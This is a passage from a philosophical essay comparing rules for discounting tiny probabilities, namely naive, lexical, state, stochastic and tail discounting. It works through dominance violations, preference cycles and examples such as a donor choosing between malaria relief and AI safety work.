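The essay proposes a tolerance, under which the agent may merge outcomes only if their payoffs are close enough, for example within a factor of ten. C is then worth nothing and D keeps its value. But the agent still discards everything in a prospect with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times the one before. The essay concedes this but argues that such a prospect is baffling for any theory, since even its expected utility is many orders of magnitude away from almost every payoff.

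A more ordinary difficulty is that being within a factor of ten is not transitive, so it doesn't sort payoffs into groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and a prospect pays 2, 15 or 120, each with probability 0.006, and otherwise nothing. The agent may merge 2 with 15, or 15 with 120, but not all three. Either merged pair has a probability of 0.012, which is above the threshold, so the rule keeps it and drops the remaining payoff. The prospect is worth about 0.10 with the lower pair merged and about 0.81 with the upper pair merged. Whether to prefer it to a sure 0.5 therefore depends on the grouping, which is the problem merging was supposed to solve.

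Fixed bins, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, would remove that choice, but the edges of the bins would matter. Whether two utilities are within a factor of ten of each other also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If one adds 100 to every utility, 2 and 120 become 102 and 220, and the agent may now merge them.

### Failures that remain when the list is settled

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide outcomes, naive discounting would still conflict with statewise dominance. Kosonen compares a prospect that pays $1,000,000 in one very improbable state, and nothing otherwise, with one that never pays anything. If the probability of the million is below the threshold, naive discounting ranks the two equally. But the first prospect is better in one state and no worse in any other, so it should rank higher.

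*Lexical discounting* is an attempt to fix this. It ranks prospects by naive discounting and, if two of them tie, compares their full expected utilities. With ND for the value under naive discounting and EU for expected utility, X is at least as good as Y if and only if

ND(X) > ND(Y), or ND(X) = ND(Y) and EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The chance of a million dollars now breaks the tie. But improbable outcomes count in full whenever two prospects tie, so a one-in-a-quintillion chance of a large enough prize can determine the choice between them. Kosonen credits Beckstead and Thomas with the observation that this brings back some of the problems that discounting was meant to avoid.

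Lexical discounting doesn't always respect dominance either. In Kosonen's counterexample the threshold is 0.03, and utility equals the amount of money.

| | State 1 (0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better in state 2 and the same everywhere else. A gives $100 with probability 0.01 and B gives it with probability 0.02. Both are below the threshold, so the rule drops the $100 outcome from each prospect and rescales what is left:

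ND(A) = (0.50 × 10 + 0.49 × 0) / 0.99 ≈ 5.05

ND(B) = (0.49 × 10 + 0.49 × 0) / 0.98 = 5

The rule prefers A. Because there is no tie, it doesn't use the expected utilities, which are 6 for A and 6.9 for B. State 2 counts towards A, where it belongs to the common outcome of winning $10, but not towards B, where it belongs to the rare outcome of winning $100. Raising the prize in state 2 therefore moves probability from an outcome that counts to one that doesn't. Under the rule, B would still be worth only 5 if state 2 paid a trillion dollars. Individuation by preference gives exactly the outcomes used here, $0, $10 and $100, so the problem doesn't come from the list of outcomes.

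According to Kosonen, Monton suggests supplementing discounting with a dominance principle, so that the agent chooses the dominant option when there is one and otherwise follows the discounted values. In this example, the agent's preferences become cyclic if a sure $5.02 is added as a third option. The agent prefers A, which is worth about 5.05, to the sure $5.02, and prefers the sure $5.02 to B, which is worth 5. But B dominates A, so the agent also prefers B to A.

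Dominance also does not settle some cases where discounting overlooks an obvious difference. In an example from Barrington, a surgeon can implant one of two devices to treat a patient's depression. Each works for a different genetic type, and the patient has a 0.499 chance of being each type. In the remaining 0.002 of cases, either device will paralyse the patient, but only the second will cure the depression. If 0.002 is below the threshold, discounting ranks the devices equally. The surgeon should clearly choose the second, but it does not dominate the first state by state, because the first does better for one of the genetic types. Stochastic dominance gives the right answer here, but adding it to naive discounting would not remove the cycle, because B also stochastically dominates A.

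### Cibinel's dilemma

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that discounters face a more general problem. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which people should ignore. Discounters therefore need a procedure that separates these harmless cases from cases like Pascal's mugging. Cibinel claims that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts, as bad as those of expected utility theory without a limit on utilities, or produces circular preferences.

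Naive discounting with a fixed threshold and a fixed list avoids both results, but only because it has no such procedure. It assigns each prospect a number, so its rankings can't be cyclic, and it never counts a prize whose probability is below the threshold. However, it values a 0.5 chance of about 100 at nothing.

Merging outcomes without a tolerance leads to fanaticism. Let the threshold be 1 in a million, and let ε be any smaller positive probability. Suppose a prospect gives a jackpot J with probability ε, 1 unit with probability 1 in a million minus ε, and otherwise nothing. The combined probability of the two prizes just reaches the threshold, so the agent merges them and the jackpot contributes ε × J to the prospect's value. However small ε is, a large enough J makes this prospect better than any given sure thing. Adding dominance to naive discounting instead leads to cyclic preferences,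 as with A, B and the sure $5.02.

Cibinel argues that letting the discounting threshold vary with the context brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles. Cibinel concludes that, without a general framework that justifies discounting, one has to accept the problems of fanaticism or question whether a theory of how people ought to choose is possible. Monton had already admitted to having no finished theory to offer.

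Cibinel criticizes tail discounting, among other rules. Tail discounting removes a probability of t from each end of a prospect. With a fixed threshold, it also gives each prospect a number, so it can't produce cycles. It isn't reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense either, because it ignores any prize whose total probability is below t. If it is fanatical, it must be in a narrower sense, possibly one that involves probabilities at the threshold itself.

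Suppose an agent has a chance t of winning a jackpot J and otherwise receives 100. Tail discounting ignores the jackpot and values this gamble at 100. The agent could instead take a slightly higher chance of the jackpot, t + ε, and otherwise receive nothing. Tail discounting removes probability t from the best outcomes and t from the worst, which leaves a value of εJ/(1 − 2t). However small ε is, if J is large enough, the agent will give up an almost certain 100 to raise the chance of the jackpot by ε. Whether this is as bad as ordinary fanaticism is debatable. A tail discounter accepts such a trade only if the new total chance of the jackpot exceeds t, whereas an expected utility maximizer would accept it whatever the initial chance.

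## Cutoffs on states of the world

Naive discounting removes improbable outcomes from each option separately, so it can end up judging two options on different possibilities. In Kosonen's four-state pair, state 2 counted towards A but not towards B. *State discounting* applies the threshold to states instead, because all the options share them. The agent drops every state with a probability below t, rescales the rest, and gives each option X the value

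SD(X) = [Σ p(s) · u(X, s)] / [Σ p(s)],

where both sums run over the states s with p(s) ≥ t, and u(X, s) is the utility of X in state s. Kosonen breaks ties by full expected utility, as in lexical discounting.

This rule respects statewise dominance as long as every option is evaluated over the same list of states. If Y is at least as good as X in every state, it is at least as good in the states the rule keeps, and since both values have the same denominator, Y's cannot be lower. If the values tie, the rule compares full expected utilities, and Y's is higher provided that Y does better in some state with positive probability. In the four-state pair, the rule drops states 2 and 3 for both prospects, which leaves each worth 5, and the tie-breaker correctly picks B.

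Kosonen describes state discounting as ignoring very small changes in probability instead of very small probabilities. Suppose one operation would save a patient with probability 0.60 and another with probability 0.61, and the second works whenever the first would. Survival and death are both likely with either operation, so naive discounting with a threshold of 0.02 ignores nothing. But the choice of operation affects survival only in a state with probability 0.01, which state discounting ignores. The tie-breaker would still favour the second operation if the two were otherwise equal, but if the second left a slightly longer scar, state discounting would favour the first.

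### How finely to divide the states

States are as easy to split as outcomes, and if they are split finely enough, each one's probability falls below the cutoff and the rule ignores them all. Kosonen calls this the *state individuation problem* and suggests dividing states by utility, as with outcomes, so that two possibilities belong to the same state if each option under comparison is exactly as good in one as in the other.

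This answer makes the list of states depend on the options. If someone compares the die bet from the beginning with a bet that never pays, the three states are a losing face (one, two or three), a four or five, and a six. But if the alternative pays 12 on a one, 6 on a two or three, and nothing otherwise, the losing faces split into two states, even though the die bet still pays nothing on any of them. The one is now a separate state with probability 1/6, so with a threshold of 1/5 the rule drops it.

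An agent who divides states by utility therefore has to decide which options to consider together. Kosonen distinguishes three forms of the rule. In *pairwise* state discounting, the agent compares two options at a time and lists the states anew for each pair. In *set-dependent* state discounting, the agent uses one list of states for all the available options. In *baseline* state discounting, the agent compares each option with a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing.

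### Two options at a time

Kosonen tests the pairwise form on three prospects that depend on a random number from 1 to 100. The threshold is 0.02, and utility equals the amount of money.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

In a comparison of A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state, because each prospect has the same outcome for both. That state has probability 0.02, which just reaches the threshold, so the rule keeps it. A is worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 and B is worth 10, so A is better.

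C pays $1,000 only on the number 1, so when B is compared with C, that number is a state by itself, with probability 0.01, and the rule drops it. On the other 99 numbers, B pays $10 and C pays $1, so B is better.

When the agent compares A and C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, because C pays $1,000 on one and $1 on the other. Each state's probability is below the threshold, so the agent ignores both. On the remaining numbers A pays nothing and C pays $1, so C is better. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

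This violates *acyclicity*, the principle that if each option in a chain is better than the next, the last is not better than the first. Expected utility theory avoids the cycle because it assigns A a value of 20, C 10.99 and B 10. The cycle arises because small differences in probability add up. Going from B to C, the agent gives up $9 of nearly certain money to raise the chance of $1,000 by one percentage point, an increase the rule ignores. Going from C to A, the agent gives up another dollar for another percentage point, which the rule also ignores. But going straight from B to A raises the chance by two percentage points at once, which is too large an increase for the rule to ignore.

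In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker whose preferences have the same structure. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But three lumps taste sweeter than one, and the drinker prefers three to one.

When A, B and C are all available, the pairwise form doesn't identify a best option, because each is worse than one of the others. A more lenient principle that Gustafsson discusses rules out an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. No option in this cycle is beaten in that way, so the principle permits all three.

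Someone with cyclic preferences can also be exploited. If they start with A, they will swap it for C, and then C for B. They will then pay a dollar to swap B for A, since A is still worth 19 after the fee and B is worth only 10. They end up with A again and one dollar less. Gustafsson concedes that an agent who knows about all the offers in advance could refuse an early swap, but argues that other sequences of offers exploit even agents with foresight.

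The devil's tickets from Beckstead and Thomas produce a much longer cycle. Suppose each new ticket pays out only in states where the previous one also pays. At each swap, the state where both tickets pay is far more probable than the state where only the old one pays. If the rule keeps the more probable state, the agent prefers the new ticket because it pays ten times as much. If the rule drops that state, it also drops the less probable one, and the tie-breaker selects the new ticket. The agent therefore accepts all 50,000 swaps. Yet with Monton's threshold, the agent prefers the original year of life to the last ticket, because the rule ignores the ticket's tiny chance of paying anything. Pairwise state discounting therefore avoids the choice between timidity and recklessness only because its rankings are not transitive.

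Under this rule, a trivial change in one option can also change the value of the other. Suppose B paid one cent more on the number 1. States 1 and 2 would then count as separate in the comparison with A, each would fall below the threshold, and A's value would drop from 20 to 0. Naive discounting does not have this further problem, because splitting one option's payoffs can change only that option's value.

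### The whole menu at once

Set-dependent state discounting avoids a cycle within a single choice. When A, B and C are all available, the numbers 1 and 2 count as separate states in evaluating all three options, because C has a different outcome for each. The rule drops both states, which leaves B worth 10, C worth 1 and A worth 0, so the agent chooses B.

If C is then withdrawn, the numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state with probability 0.02, A is worth 20 again, and the agent chooses A. C was not the best option in either case, but its presence determines whether the agent takes A or B. If the options are offered two at a time, the set-dependent form gives the same cycle as the pairwise form.

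Kosonen shows that this violates two widely accepted principles of choice. *Contraction consistency* requires that a permissible option remain permissible when other options are removed. This fails because B is permissible when A, B and C are available, but not when only A and B are. *Strong expansion consistency* requires that if X is permissible in a set that includes Y, and Y is permissible after more options are added, then X is still permissible too. But A is permissible when the only options are A and B, and adding C makes B permissible and A impermissible.

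This may not bother some people much. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, accepts that a third option may affect how two others compare if there is a good enough explanation. It is hard to see what the explanation would be here, since adding C does not change the random number generator, what A and B yield, or what the agent knows about either.

An unattractive third option can have the same effect. Let D lose $2 on the number 1 and $1 on every other number. D is worse than A and B whatever happens, but it separates 1 from 2 just as C does, so adding D to the menu also makes the agent choose B over A. A salesperson who wanted to sell B could offer D alongside it. St Jules suggests removing dominated options before comparing the rest. This would remove D but not C, which pays more than A on most numbers and more than B on the number 1.

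Longer menus make the problem worse. If a casino offered 100 further bets, each paying a prize on a different number, every number would be a separate state with probability 0.01. The rule would drop them all and leave the agent without advice, even about A and B. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would restore every number, and the rule would then give the same results as expected utility.

### The same chances on two coins

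Neither the pairwise nor the set-dependent form respects stochastic dominance. In Kosonen's *Two Coins* case, two prospects depend on different coins, each with a small chance of landing on its edge. The threshold is 0.03.

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the first coin | $10 (0.50) | $0 (0.49) | $100 (0.01) |
| B, on the second coin | $10 (0.49) | $0 (0.49) | $100 (0.02) |

Both prospects give at least $10 with probability 0.51, but B has twice the chance of $100, so it is better by stochastic dominance. To apply state discounting, the agent needs nine states that specify how both coins land. The rule drops the five in which either coin lands on its edge, because none has a probability above 0.02. The remaining four have a total probability of 0.9702.

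| First coin, second coin | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled probability | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |

A is now worth 5.05 and B is worth 5, so the rule prefers A. It preferred B in the four-state pair, even though the prizes and their probabilities were the same. The only change is that the prizes now depend on two coins instead of one set of states, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about how much they are likely to win.

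St Jules describes a fix called *statewise sorting*, although for a different kind of rule. The agent orders each option's payoffs from worst to best and compares them position by position. In Two Coins, both prospects pay nothing over the worst 0.49 of probability and $10 over the next 0.49. Then A pays $10 and B pays $100 over the next 0.01, and both pay $100 over the last 0.01. This is the four-state pair again, so state discounting drops the last two states, the prospects tie, and the tie-breaker picks B. More generally, sorting turns stochastic dominance into statewise dominance, which state discounting respects when the options share a list of states.

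But sorting does not remove the cycle. The payoffs of all three random-number prospects already run from worst to best as the number goes down from 100 to 1, so sorting does not change the comparisons between them.

### Comparing each option with doing nothing

Baseline state discounting compares each option with the status quo. The agent uses this comparison to divide the states, works out the option's value, and only then compares the options with each other. Each option has a single value that doesn't depend on which other options are available, so the rule produces no cycles.

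But the options no longer share a list of states, and the argument that state discounting respects dominance depended on a shared list. If doing nothing brings the same result in every state, grouping the states by utility just means grouping them by the option's own payoffs. The rule then reduces to lexical discounting and ranks A above B in the four-state pair, by 5.05 to 5, although B dominates A.

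In another example from Kosonen, with larger stakes, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and two space programmes might extend that. The threshold is just above 2 percent, and utility is the length of humanity's future in billions of years. Both programmes have the same small cost, which is left out here.

| Event | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
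| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better than Programme 2 if E₂ happens and equally good otherwise. But when Programme 1 is compared with doing nothing, its two events with a five-billion-year future form one state with probability 0.02, which the rule drops. Programme 1's value is then (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1)/0.98 ≈ 1.03. When Programme 2 is compared with doing nothing, E₁ and E₂ form one state with probability 0.04, which the rule keeps, and it drops only E₃. Programme 2's value is then (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1)/0.99 ≈ 1.04, so the rule recommends Programme 2 even though it is worse.

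The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking. In the random-number case, suppose the agent either starts with nothing or already holds C.

| Baseline | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Someone with no ticket ranks A first, but someone who already holds C ranks A last, because C separates the two numbers on which A pays. Both face the same three final prospects and have the same information.

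In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) first ask whether "doing nothing" is clear enough to serve as a baseline. They grant that it is for the sake of argument, then find problems for people who are averse to risk in the difference they make. In one case, a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) if the agent does nothing. One option makes it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Another makes it worth 10 on heads and, say, 21 on tails. The second option is better by stochastic dominance. But the first adds exactly 10 however the coin lands, while the second adds either nothing or 21, so someone sufficiently averse to this kind of risk chooses the first. Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to very similar problems, and that a person with this risk aversion who dropped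 the baseline and measured the difference between each pair of options instead would have cyclic preferences.

St Jules objects to the baseline on other grounds. For someone who cares only about consequences, it should not matter which option counts as inaction. If the baseline is the agent's current plan, the rule may also favour that plan just because it is already in place. St Jules considers using a randomly chosen available option as the baseline instead, but then the ranking again depends on which options are available.

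### A small chance of averting a catastrophe

State discounting can be used to justify ignoring causes where one person's contribution will almost certainly change nothing, which may explain its appeal. This use comes up in debates about longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally. In the thesis *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting does not undermine longtermism. Kosonen considers a donor who can give $10,000 either to the Against Malaria Foundation, where it would save about two lives, or to work on AI safety.

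The estimate for AI safety starts from a 0.1 percent risk of an AI-driven existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. It assumes that a billion dollars of spending would remove one hundredth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000. The donor's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of a billion dollars, so it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. An online *Summary* of the paper puts the number of future people at 12 trillion if humanity survives for another 87,000 years. With that many people, the donation to AI safety would save 1,200 lives in expectation.

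Kosonen treats the two malaria lives as certain and divides the possibilities by whether the donation to AI safety makes a difference.

| | Catastrophe regardless | Donation averts catastrophe | No catastrophe regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.999 |
| AI safety | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| Malaria charity | catastrophe, 2 lives saved | catastrophe, 2 lives saved | no catastrophe, 2 lives saved |

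The probability of the catastrophe itself is above both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's, but the probability of the middle state is below both. A donor who used either threshold would therefore ignore the middle state. In the other two states the malaria charity does better by two lives, so the donor should give to it. Monton's threshold is much lower, and a donor who used it would count the middle state and still favour AI safety.

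The baseline form gives the same verdict as the other two only if utilities measure gains over doing nothing, as they do when Kosonen compares the malaria charity with the baseline. If utilities measured the total value of the future, dropping the middle state and rescaling would raise the probability of a safe future for the AI safety option but not for the malaria charity. The increase is about 1 in 10 billion, but with 12 trillion future people it is worth nearly 1,200 lives. AI safety would then win because of the step meant to remove its benefit. The pairwise and set-dependent forms avoid this because they rescale the same states for both options.

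All three forms also rely on treating "the donation averts a catastrophe" as one state. Kosonen objects that this division is arbitrary, since an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, which would probably differ in how much value was lost. Dividing the states by utility would split the middle state into many smaller ones. For this donor the verdict might not change, because the whole state is already below most thresholds. But the same division would also make the rule ignore large effects. Suppose a programme has a 20 percent chance of averting a catastrophe, spread evenly over 500 scenarios with different values. Each scenario has a probability of 0.0004, so a rule with a threshold of 0.001 ignores them all and treats the programme as useless.

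The states in which the donation makes no difference would probably split as well. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen points out that every passing second could add a little utility to the world. If futures of slightly different lengths are different states, "no catastrophe regardless" splits into states whose probabilities may all be below the threshold.

A discounter could still keep the three-state division, insisting that what matters is making a difference to the catastrophe. Kosonen shows that the pairwise form then produces another cycle. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, the threshold is 2 percent, and the donor has three options.

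| | Risk of catastrophe | Lives saved for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |

Pure AI safety beats the malaria charity because a difference of two percentage points reaches the threshold. The malaria charity beats mixed AI safety because the rule ignores a difference of one point and the malaria charity saves an extra life. Mixed AI safety beats pure AI safety for the same reason.

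Under the set-dependent form, the donor chooses pure AI safety if the only alternative is the malaria charity. If mixed AI safety is also available, the two-point difference splits into two states of one point each. The rule drops both, so adding a second way to reduce the risk of catastrophe makes the donor give to the malaria charity instead.

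## Cutting the ends of the distribution: stochastic and tail discounting

Naive and state discounting apply the threshold to individual outcomes or states, so whoever describes the prospect can push one below the threshold by dividing it. Stochastic and tail discounting first rank a prospect's outcomes by value, then apply the threshold to the probability of getting an outcome at least as good, or at most as good, as a given level. In the die bet, the probability of winning 30 or more is 1/6, and it stays 1/6 even if someone divides the six into cases by where on the table the die stops.

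These probabilities are *cumulative*, because they add up the chances of all outcomes from some level onwards. Bernoulli began with a cumulative chance in 1728, the 1/32 chance of winning 32 coins or more, but threw out the prize of 16 because the chance of winning exactly that much is also 1/32. If he had used cumulative chances throughout, he would have kept the prize of 16, because the chance of winning at least 16 coins is 1/16.

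### Counting utility in layers

Kosonen bases stochastic discounting on a less familiar way of calculating expected utility. The agent divides the utility scale into layers and multiplies the height of each layer by the probability of reaching its top, rather than multiplying each prize by its probability. The die bet, which pays 30 on a six, 6 on a four or a five, and otherwise 0, has two layers, one from 0 to 6 and one from 6 to 30.

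| Layer | Height | Probability of reaching the top | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 6 | 6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| From 6 to 30 | 24 | 1/6 | 4 |

The total is 7, as before. *Stochastic discounting* leaves out every layer whose top the agent reaches with a probability below t. Suppose the positive utilities in a prospect X are u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The positive part of X's value is then

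V⁺(X) = P₁u₁ + P₂(u₂ − u₁) + … + Pₘ(uₘ − uₘ₋₁),

where uₘ is the highest level with Pₘ ≥ t. If even P₁ is below t, the positive part is 0. For losses the agent works downwards from zero in the same way, using the probability of doing at most that well, and then adds the two parts together. If two prospects tie, Kosonen compares their full expected utilities.

With a threshold of 1/5, the rule ignores the upper layer of the die bet, so the bet is worth 3, the same as if the six paid 6 instead of 30. In general, the rule reduces improbable prizes to uₘ, the largest prize that is not too improbable, and still counts them as wins. Naive discounting treats the six as impossible, so it values the same bet at only 2.4.

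Stochastic discounting needs a zero point because it treats gains and losses separately. Kosonen describes one version that uses an objectively neutral level of utility and another that measures changes from a baseline.

In the asbestos case, the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the probability of releasing asbestos is 1 in 10,000, and the harm is −20,000. The probability of an outcome of −20,000 or worse is above the threshold, so the harm counts in full and drilling is worth −1.0001, however many colours the householder lists. This value would stay the same if brown asbestos were slightly worse, at −20,001. The extra unit of harm would have a probability of 1 in 20,000 and would drop out, but the other 20,000 units would still count. Naive discounting treated the two colours as separate outcomes because of the same small difference, and so ignored the whole danger.

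Stochastic discounting also gives a reasonable value to the earlier prospect, which offered a 0.5 chance of one of 100 prizes between 100.01 and 101. With a threshold of 0.01, naive discounting valued this prospect at zero. Stochastic discounting lowers the top prize by 0.01 and values the prospect at about 50.25.

Kosonen's four-state pair caused trouble for naive, lexical and baseline state discounting. With a threshold of 0.03, A gives $10 with probability 0.50 and $100 with probability 0.01, while B gives $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. Both give at least $10 with probability 0.51, so the layer from $0 to $10 adds 0.51 × 10 = 5.1 to each. The layer from $10 to $100 is ignored for both because the probability of reaching $100 is below the threshold. The prospects therefore tie, and B wins the tie-breaker because its expected utility is 6.9 and A's is 6. The result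 would be the same if the prizes depended on two separate coins, because the rule depends only on the probability of reaching each level, not on the states that lead there.

### Removing both tails

Beckstead and Thomas propose *tail discounting* as a refined version of Bernoulli's idea, which they later criticize. A payoff is in the right tail of a prospect if the probability of getting that payoff or better is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or worse is below it. Payoffs in neither tail are *normal*. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of a prospect is its expected value given that a normal payoff occurs.

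On the four-state pair, an agent using this version still prefers A, the worse prospect, by 5.05 to 5. The only payoff in a tail is $100, so the agent drops it and rescales the remaining probabilities, as under naive discounting.

The trouble comes from payoffs that straddle the edge of a tail. In A, the probability of getting more than $10 is 0.01, below the threshold, but the probability of getting $10 or more is 0.51, far above it. Beckstead and Thomas say such a payoff should belong partly to the tail. In Kosonen's formal statement, the agent lowers the probability of the straddling payoff until they have removed a total probability of exactly t from that end.

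It helps to imagine the outcomes laid out from worst to best along a line of length 1, with each outcome taking up a length equal to its probability. The agent then cuts a length t off each end, wherever the cuts happen to fall, and averages what is left. If q(z) is the utility at the point z on the line, the value of X is

TD(X) = [1/(1 − 2t)] · ∫ q(z) dz, with z running from t to 1 − t.

Statisticians call this a trimmed mean. The threshold has to be below 1/2, or nothing would be left.

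For A and B, the upper cut falls at 0.97, in the middle of the stretch that pays $10. The table gives the probabilities before and after the agent trims the ends.

| | $0 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| A, after | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B, before | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| B, after | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0 |

What remains is the same for both, so each is worth 0.48 × 10/0.94 ≈ 5.11, and the tie-breaker decides.

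Kosonen breaks the tie by full expected utility, whereas Beckstead and Thomas use the expected value of the parts the agent cuts off. The two tie-breakers always agree if the agent cuts exactly t from each end. Let M be the average of the middle part and E the average of the two tails together. The full expected utility is (1 − 2t)M + 2tE, so when two prospects have the same M, the one with the higher E has the higher expected utility. Here the tails average 20 for A and 35 for B, so B ranks higher under both tie-breakers.

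### Where the two rules disagree

In the asbestos case, tail discounting gives the same verdict whether the householder lists one colour or two, but it is the opposite of the verdict under stochastic discounting. The agent cuts a probability of 1/15,000 from the bad end. That leaves only 1/10,000 − 1/15,000 = 1/30,000 for the asbestos. Drilling is worth

(0.99983 × 1 − 20,000/30,000)/0.99987 ≈ 0.33,

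which is better than leaving the wall alone. The danger is too probable to fall entirely within the tail, yet two-thirds of it does.

A defender of tail discounting could reply that the threshold was chosen with naive discounting in mind, and that a tail discounter should pick a lower one. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, tail discounting counts nine-tenths of the danger and forbids drilling. But at any threshold t, tail discounting subtracts t from the probability of the worst results, however probable they are, while stochastic discounting subtracts nothing once the cumulative probability reaches t.

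The drawback of stochastic discounting is a sudden jump in value at the threshold. If the chance of releasing asbestos were 1 in 15,001, the rule would ignore it and value drilling at almost exactly 1. If the chance were 1 in 15,000, the rule would count the danger in full and value drilling at about −0.33. No plausible measurement of asbestos risk could distinguish these two probabilities. Under tail discounting, the weight on a danger rises gradually from zero as its probability passes the threshold, so small errors in an estimate have smaller effects.

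Pruss proposes a rule that combines features of both. The agent divides the threshold ε equally between the two ends. At the top, the agent finds the smallest value that the prospect exceeds with probability at most ε/2 and reduces anything higher to that value. At the bottom, the agent raises the worst results in the same way. Like stochastic discounting, this rule caps extreme results instead of removing them. It needs no zero point, because it treats the two ends alike whether they are gains or losses, but it keeps the jump.

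Pruss argued against naive discounting with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to 998. All three rules value this game at its expected value, $498.50. With ε = 1/500, Pruss's rule changes the 998 to 997 and the −1 to 0, and the two changes cancel. With t = 1/500, stochastic discounting makes the same two changes, while tail discounting removes the two best and the two worst results, which leaves the average unchanged.

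Stochastic and tail discounting handle continuous prospects just as easily. Under tail discounting, Beckstead and Thomas's random lifespan of between 0 and 1 year is worth exactly half a year, because the cuts at the two ends cancel out. Under stochastic discounting, it is worth (1 − t²)/2 years. For any threshold t that anyone has seriously proposed, this is less than a second short of half a year.

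### What the St Petersburg game is worth

In the version of the St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, the probability of winning at least 2ⁿ is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. If the threshold is 1 in 1,024, or (1/2)¹⁰, the largest prize that a stochastic discounter counts in full is the eleventh, 2,048, because the probability of winning at least that much is exactly 1 in 1,024. The first eleven prizes each contribute 1 unit. The discounter treats every larger prize as 2,048. These larger prizes have a total probability of 1 in 2,048, so together they add 1 more unit, and the game is worth 12 units.

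A tail discounter removes the eleventh prize and all the higher ones, since their total probability is exactly the threshold. The ten remaining prizes contribute 10 units. The agent also removes a probability of 1 in 1,024 from the lowest prize, which costs 2/1,024 of a unit, and rescales:

(10 − 2/1,024)/(1 − 2/1,024) ≈ 10.02.

With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the two values are 52 and about 51, which are still finite and low enough that a player might pay them without looking foolish. Bernoulli's game had prizes half as large. If he had treated a cumulative chance of 1/32 as zero and reduced every prize above 16 to 16, he would have valued the game at 3 coins instead of 2.

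The reduction resembles Cramer's explanation that a sensible person values all sums above 2²⁴ coins equally. But Cramer's cap applies to wealth itself and stays the same in every gamble. A stochastic discounter who treats 2,048 as the ceiling in this game would count a million units in full if the chance of getting them were 1 in 100.

In this game, halving the threshold adds only one unit to its value, so it hardly matters that nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. Cramer's objection that he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero matters more when the prizes grow faster. If they were 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, stochastic discounting with a threshold of 1 in 1,024 would value the game at about 110 million units, and halving the threshold would raise that to about 550 million.

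### Rank-dependent utility

Stochastic and tail discounting belong to a larger family of rules that economists call *rank-dependent*, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the others as well as on its probability. The general formula uses a *risk function* r, which turns cumulative probabilities into weights, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1:

RDU(X) = Σ [r(P(at least u)) − r(P(more than u))] · u,

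where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. If r(p) = p, the bracket is just the probability of getting u, and the formula gives expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this form, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as an account of how rational people may respond to risk. Take r(p) = p², which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. In the die bet, the prize of 30 gets a weight of (1/6)² = 1/36 and the prize of 6 gets (1/2)² − (1/6)² = 8/36. The bet is worth (30 + 48)/36 ≈ 2.17 instead of 7. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that one can get the same total by dividing the prizes into layers, multiplying each layer's height by the weighted probability of reaching it, and adding the results. For the die bet, this gives 6 × 1/4 + 24 × 1/36 ≈ 2.17.

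When the discounting rules are written with layers, they differ from expected utility only in the shape of r. In the table, Pruss's threshold ε is 2t, so that a threshold of t applies to each end of the distribution.

| Rule | r(p) near 0 | r(p) in between | r(p) near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p | p | p |
| Stochastic discounting, for gains | 0 | p | p |
| Pruss's rule | 0 | p | 1 |
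| Tail discounting | 0 | (p − t)/(1 − 2t) | 1 |

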